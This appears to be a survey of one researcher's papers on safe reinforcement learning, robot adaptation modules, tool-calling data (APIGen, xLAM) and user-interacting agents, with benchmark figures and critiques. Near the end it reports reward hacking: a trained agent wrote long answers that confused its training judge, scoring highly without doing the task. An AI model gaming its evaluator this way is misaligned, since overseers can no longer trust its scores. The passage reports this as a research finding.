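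*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two newer methods, CAPS and CCAC, that also accept a new limit after training. CAPS does this by switching between policies trained in advance. *DexDICE* (2026) reports a method that stays within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. It learns from ten high-reward episodes, ten safe ones and the rest of the data without reward or cost labels. These results use a re-curated version of the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2023 scores.

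Users have also identified problems with the scoring:

- *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) warns that its own results don't establish safety in each state, because the test checks only average cost.
- Training often discounts later costs, but the benchmark's scores don't. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts the limit on the same assumption as CVPO and the benchmark, that costs are spread evenly, which will be wrong when violations cluster at one point in an episode.
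- *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) attributes a different cost formula to the benchmark, (C − Cmin) / (Cmax − Cmin). A score of 1 would then mean the highest cost on record instead of the limit. This may only be a slip in the write-up, but readers should check the formula before they compare scores across papers.

### Many limits and several constraints: the work with Yihang Yao

CDT accounts for a changeable limit when it learns from recordings. Later in 2023, Liu worked on the same problem for agents that learn from new trials in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with Yihang Yao as equal first author. Yao, a CMU colleague, had contributed to both offline papers and later led the 2026 paper on agents that question users.

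Training a separate policy for every possible limit would take too many trials, so the method, CCPO, collects data under only a few limits and generalizes to the rest. It first learns to estimate future reward and cost for any limit by splitting each estimate into a part that depends on the situation and action and a part that depends only on the limit. It then calculates CVPO-style targets for many limits, including ones it has never tried, and trains a single network to reproduce them all, with the limit as an extra input.

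Yao and Liu trained CCPO with limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested it at 13 limits from 10 to 70. They compared it with mixtures of separate TRPO policies. On the drone's Run task, both methods earned about 460 points, but CCPO exceeded the limit by 0.2 on average and the mixtures by 48. With six training limits instead of three, the mixtures still exceeded it by 30. The mixtures were safer on the ant's Run task, where they exceeded the limit by 0.2 on average, compared with 3.1 for CCPO. The theoretical bound on CCPO's violations assumes that the two-part split is accurate. The method also inherits CVPO's heavy computation.

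Yao was the sole first author, and Liu the second, of *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao et al., 2023), a paper on agents with several constraints at once. It gives the example of a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and not drive too slowly. In one situation, steering back into the lane also avoids a collision. If training adds the two penalties together, it overstates the danger and the car becomes too cautious. The lane and minimum-speed rules may conflict, and the car can get stuck without learning to follow either.

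Each constraint has a gradient, the direction in which to change the network to reduce that constraint's cost. At every update, the method, GradS, goes through the gradients in random order and drops any that is nearly parallel or nearly opposite to one it has already kept. It then picks one of the remaining gradients at random and scales it by the fraction of gradients kept. Because the order changes each time, a constraint dropped at one update can be kept at a later one.

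Yao and colleagues tested GradS with four standard algorithms that use penalty weights. In a car task with a boundary and both upper and lower speed limits, GradS earned an average reward of 197, and its worst cost was 0.72 times the limit. Adding all the penalties together earned 22, with a cost of 2.94. Choosing one constraint at random earned 213 but exceeded the limit, with a cost of 1.44. On a simpler task with two constraints, GradS also exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 1.10, compared with 1.03 for adding the penalties.

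GradS needs new trials, and Yao and colleagues left an offline version to future work. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) have since studied offline learning with several constraints and found two problems with CDT. Each constraint adds a remaining-cost input at every step, which lengthens the sequence, and computation grows with the square of that length. CDT also severely violated its limits when several changed at once to combinations outside its training data. Ni and colleagues replaced the transformer with Mamba, a type of network whose computation grows only in proportion to sequence length. They also trained a separate model for each constraint to estimate a realistic reward target, and another network to combine the estimates. CORMA chose actions with 37% less delay than transformer-based methods and handled new combinations of limits better.

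## Training language models to use tools and deal with users

CDT and CCPO let one network follow many cost limits, but only on the task it was trained for. A household robot would need to learn new tasks from a few demonstrations after it left the factory. In October 2023, a few months before his first papers with the Salesforce group, Liu took up this problem with a technique borrowed from language models.

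### Adding small modules to a robot's network

In *TAIL*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started from a network that had already learned many robot tasks. The usual way to teach such a network more tasks is full fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network on new demonstrations. This takes a lot of computation and tends to overwrite old skills. In one test, a fully fine-tuned network had once reached 79% success on a group of tasks, but when it returned to those tasks and trained on the same demonstrations again, it reached only 53%.

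TAIL leaves most of the original network alone and trains small modules attached to it. The best of the four kinds the researchers tried was low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, W. LoRA replaces W with

W + αAB,

where α is a scaling factor, and A and B are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and A and B are eight numbers wide, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The robot keeps a separate module for each group of tasks, so learning a new group can't damage an old one. But something has to tell the robot which module to load.

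In the tests, a simulated robot arm learned 40 kitchen tasks and then five more groups of eight tasks, with 40 demonstrations per task. LoRA trained 1.17% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, used 23% less memory, and had a 22% higher success rate on new tasks. Studies of language and vision models have often found full fine-tuning better. Liu and colleagues think it did worse here because a large network trained on so few demonstrations learns their accidental details. The modules need a good network to build on, and performance fell when the researchers retrained the network's image and language components on robot data.

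Four of the seven authors worked at Amazon Web Services, where Liu spent a summer, so the paper probably came from his work there, though it lists his affiliation as CMU.

### Function calling and APIGen

Liu's work at Salesforce began with function calling, in which a language model writes a correctly formed request to a software tool. For example, the model is given a list of tools with descriptions, and when a user asks for today's weather in Palo Alto, it writes `get_weather("Palo Alto", "today")`. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the forecast. If the user asks about Palo Alto and Paris, the model should write two requests in one reply. The model can fail by inventing a tool, leaving out a required detail or making a valid request for the wrong city.

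Public training data for this task often contained such errors. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) used the fact that a function call, unlike ordinary chat, can be tested by running it. Liu was the first of 17 authors on the paper, published in June 2024.

The researchers first collected tools. An existing collection, ToolBench, had 16,464 web services, of which they kept the 3,539 that worked and had usable documentation. They added 134 Python functions. To make a training example, their software randomly picks one or more tools, a few sample questions with answers, and a set of instructions. A language model then writes a new question and the function calls that answer it. Some of the instructions ask for vague or misspelled questions, like those of real users. Each example has to pass three checks:

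1. **Format:** The software checks that it can read the example and that every tool and argument in it exists.
2. **Execution:** It runs the calls and discards any that fail, for example because of a missing argument or a timeout.
3. **Meaning:** Another language model compares the question, the calls and the results, and rejects the example if they don't match. A question with two requests fails if the results answer only one.

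Examples that pass can serve as samples for later rounds. The researchers asked each of four language models for 40,000 examples. DeepSeek-V2-Chat did best, with 84% of its examples accepted, compared with 34% for DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which had 15,496 examples fail the execution check. Salesforce released about 60,000 examples from the two best models.

The check on meaning is probably the least reliable, because one language model judges another and may share its mistakes. The criteria also cover only correctness, not whether a call could do harm.

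Liu and colleagues used the data to train two small models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They tested them on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking that then used 2,000 test cases. On 15 June 2024 the larger model ranked 6th with 85.65%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 82.94%. The model it was built from ranked 45th with 40.41%. The smaller model ranked 24th with 74.41%.

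When the researchers put rejected examples back into the training data, scores fell, especially for the smaller model, which suggests that the checks helped. But some of the gain over the starting model may have come from training on data similar to the test, since the researchers took their types of question from the Berkeley benchmark. APIGen also covered only single exchanges, with no follow-up from the user.

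### The xLAM models

*xLAM* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of five "large action models" trained partly on the APIGen data. Salesforce uses this term for language models trained mainly to call tools and carry out tasks. Liu was one of five joint first authors. The paper came out in September 2024 and later appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 NAACL conference, according to his ACL Anthology page.

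The 2025 survey *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* uses "large action model" more narrowly, for models that manage complex workflows rather than those that call a single function. It treats xLAM as an early example, although Salesforce built two of the five xLAM models specifically for function calling.

The researchers put most of their effort into the data. They converted existing datasets to one format and looked for calls to non-existent tools and for invented details. They also shuffled the order of the tools and used 15 output formats, so that the models wouldn't depend on one layout. In a trial with 7-billion-parameter models, these variations raised success by 18.3% on ToolQuery, 60 tasks about looking up information. Cleaning the data added a further 23.4%. APIGen supplied half the training data for the two function-calling models.

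On 3 September 2024, the largest xLAM model, with 141 billion parameters, ranked first on the second version of the Berkeley leaderboard with a score of 87.31%. A version of GPT-4 came second with 85.79%. The 7-billion-parameter function-calling model, built on the same base as the larger APIGen model, ranked 17th.

Results on the ToolQuery tasks were more mixed. GPT-4 solved 75% of them and the best xLAM models 68%. When the researchers presented the same tasks in xLAM's format, the largest xLAM model solved 73% and GPT-4 57%. That comparison favours xLAM, which had been trained on that format.

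### From single requests to conversations

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, April 2025) extended the APIGen approach to conversations such as a shoe exchange, where the customer may not give the order number, the new size and the reason in one message, and the shop has rules about what it will exchange. Akshara Prabhakar and Liu were joint first authors.

Writing a whole conversation in one go is hard for a language model, because each turn depends on the results of earlier calls and one error can ruin the rest. The researchers therefore start with a blueprint, which sets out what the customer wants, the correct calls and the information the customer should receive. Software runs the calls and checks them against the business's rules, then a panel of language models votes on whether they do what the customer asked. If a blueprint fails, the model that wrote it receives the reasons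 and tries again. These retries raised the blueprints' success rate from 28% to 70%.

Harder tasks come from joining approved blueprints for the same type of customer. The software then checks each combined task against the rules again, because the task might, for instance, require both canceling and returning the same order.

In the second stage, one language model played the customer and GPT-4o played the agent. The customer model had a goal but no information about which tools existed, and it revealed the details of its request gradually. The researchers kept a conversation only if the agent's changes to the records and its answers matched the blueprint. The simulated customer sometimes drifted from its instructions, so they had it draft four replies at each turn and pick the best. They released 5,000 conversations.

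The resulting xLAM-2 models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. On 3 April 2025, two of them held first and second place on the third version of the Berkeley leaderboard, with 78.19% and 75.83%. Their advantage was in conversations, where the largest model scored 75% and GPT-4o at most 48%. On single requests contributed by real users, GPT-4o scored 80% and xLAM-2 73%.

The researchers also tested their models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The largest model solved 56.2% of the tasks, compared with 38.2% for the Llama model it started from and 52.9% for GPT-4o. Prabhakar and colleagues claim in their summary that their models outperform Claude 3.5. On τ-bench, the largest model beat the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 49.3%, but not the updated version, which scored 60.1%. The researchers built their training conversations from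 τ-bench's tools and rules, so the result doesn't measure how well the models would serve an unfamiliar business.

All these rankings are now out of date. xLAM beat GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old, and by October 2025 Liu and his co-authors were comparing a new system with GPT-5. The xLAM results are still useful evidence that carefully checked data can make a small model competitive on a narrow skill.

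### Paying for a stronger model

The xLAM models learned mainly by imitating good examples. In autumn 2025 Liu returned to RL in two papers led by Cheng Qian of Salesforce and the University of Illinois. In one of them, *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), he also returned to cost, this time measured in money. Qian and Liu were its joint first authors, and a note beside Liu's name suggests that he had already left Salesforce.

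xRouter is a small language model that either answers a question itself or pays other models for help. Its reward is

S × (K − λC),

where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the money spent, K is a fixed bonus and λ is a penalty weight. A wrong answer earns nothing however cheap it was, so the router can't do well simply by refusing to spend.

Suppose K is 10 and λ is 2. A cheap model costs 1 and is right 40% of the time, while an expensive one costs 3 and is right 90% of the time. The expected reward is 0.4 × (10 − 2 × 1) = 3.2 for the cheap model and 0.9 × (10 − 2 × 3) = 3.6 for the expensive one, so the router should choose the expensive one. If λ rises to 3, the rewards become 2.8 and 0.9, and the router should choose the cheap one.

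λ is another penalty weight, and it has the drawback that Liu tried to avoid in his doctoral work. The designer can't tell from its value how much the router will spend. In the tests, a higher λ didn't reliably reduce spending. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the average cost per question was 0.33 cents with λ at 1, 0.22 cents at 2 and 0.29 cents at 3.

With λ at 2, the router scored 83% on a set of olympiad problems. GPT-5 scored 84% in the same role, at about nine times the cost. But GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, also did the job well without special training. Across the eight tests, it was at most six percentage points less accurate than the trained router, and it always cost less, usually a little over half as much as the router. These results weaken the case for training a router.

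Qian and colleagues had also hoped the router would learn to combine several models or change models partway through a problem, but they reported that it just picked one model and formatted the answer.

### Learning from users without bothering them

A month before *xRouter*, Qian, Liu and colleagues released *UserRL* (2025), in which they trained agents to draw information out of users. Liu was the second of 13 authors. The team built eight simulated environments. In one, the agent guesses what the user is thinking of, and in another it plans travel around preferences that the user reveals gradually. A language model plays the user, and in most tasks fixed rules determine whether the agent has made progress.

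The agents first learned by imitating sample conversations. Without this step, their progress soon stalled. They then learned by RL, making eight attempts at each task, and training favoured the attempts that scored well compared with the rest of the group. A good question often earns no points until later, when the agent gets the answer right, so the researchers gave every turn in an attempt the same credit. They also made late points worth less, to encourage agents to finish sooner. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.565 on average, compared with 0.508 when late points kept their full value.

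The trained model's score of 0.565 was higher than those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.470) and GPT-4o (0.445). However, travel tasks made up almost half the test set, and the trained model had practised on similar ones. In each of the three environments the researchers had kept out of training, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o did better than the trained model.

The trained agents did better with real people than with the simulated user in the two games where the researchers tested both. In the guessing game, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 56% of the time with the simulated user and 78% with people. People tended to give fuller hints, while the simulated user often answered only "yes", "no" or "maybe". Other researchers have since used the environments. *EAU* (2026), a paper on training agents to serve users, includes them as one of its three benchmarks and compares its method with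 UserRL.

Yihang Yao led a follow-up at CMU, published at ICML in 2026, with Liu as fifth of nine authors. The team wanted agents to earn a high task reward while taking few actions that involve the user.

Because a simple penalty on user contact could make the agents worse at the task, the researchers trained specific habits instead. GPT-4o wrote sample conversations in which an agent keeps track of what it has learned, revises a guess when the evidence contradicts it, plans around the turns it has left and asks questions that narrow the possibilities. The researchers trained a small model to imitate these conversations, then trained it further with RL. Besides the penalty for turning to the user twice in a row, the RL training penalised the model for failing a task after reasoning for so long that it left turns unused.

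The tests used three UserRL environments with up to 15 turns per task. In Function-Gym the agent works out a hidden rule for numbers, in Telepathy-Gym it plays the guessing game, and in Turtle-Gym it uncovers the twist in a strange story. The table gives each model's score, followed by the share of its actions that involved the user. The first two models have 4 billion parameters.

| Task | UserRL | Yao and colleagues' method | GPT-5 |
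|---|---|---|---|
| Function-Gym | 0.53 / 38% | 0.69 / 21% | 0.74 / 14% |
| Telepathy-Gym | 0.66 / 43% | 0.66 / 19% | 0.83 / 13% |
| Turtle-Gym | 0.06 / 76% | 0.11 / 29% | 0.35 / 9% |

The new method matched or beat UserRL's score on every task and involved the user much less. GPT-5 did better than the new model on both measures on every task. The new model scored far higher than the older GPT-4o on Function-Gym and slightly higher on Telepathy-Gym, but lower on Turtle-Gym.

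"Involving the user" here covers only the turns in which the agent submits an answer for the user to check. Questions count as contact with the environment, even when a simulated user replies, so an agent could ask a dozen without raising its figure for user involvement. The results therefore show that the agents submitted fewer premature answers, but not that they asked fewer questions.

The study also found a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing the task properly. In Turtle-Gym, a small language model judged the answers during training and GPT-4o judged them in the test. The UserRL agent learned to write long answers that confused the training judge, and its test reward was only 15% of its training reward. The figure for the new method was 58%, so the problem was smaller but probably hadn't gone away.

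### Stated aims

According to Salesforce's undated profile, Liu wants to build agents that match or exceed people at everyday tasks, so that people are free from repetitive work and can get more done. He regards RL as a fundamental philosophical framework for understanding and developing intelligent agents. This view of RL fits his doctoral research and his papers since autumn 2025 better than it fits APIGen and xLAM, which relied mostly on imitation. His Hugging Face profile lists his interests as language-model agents and embodied AI. The Salesforce profile does not mention AI risk, alignment or governance.
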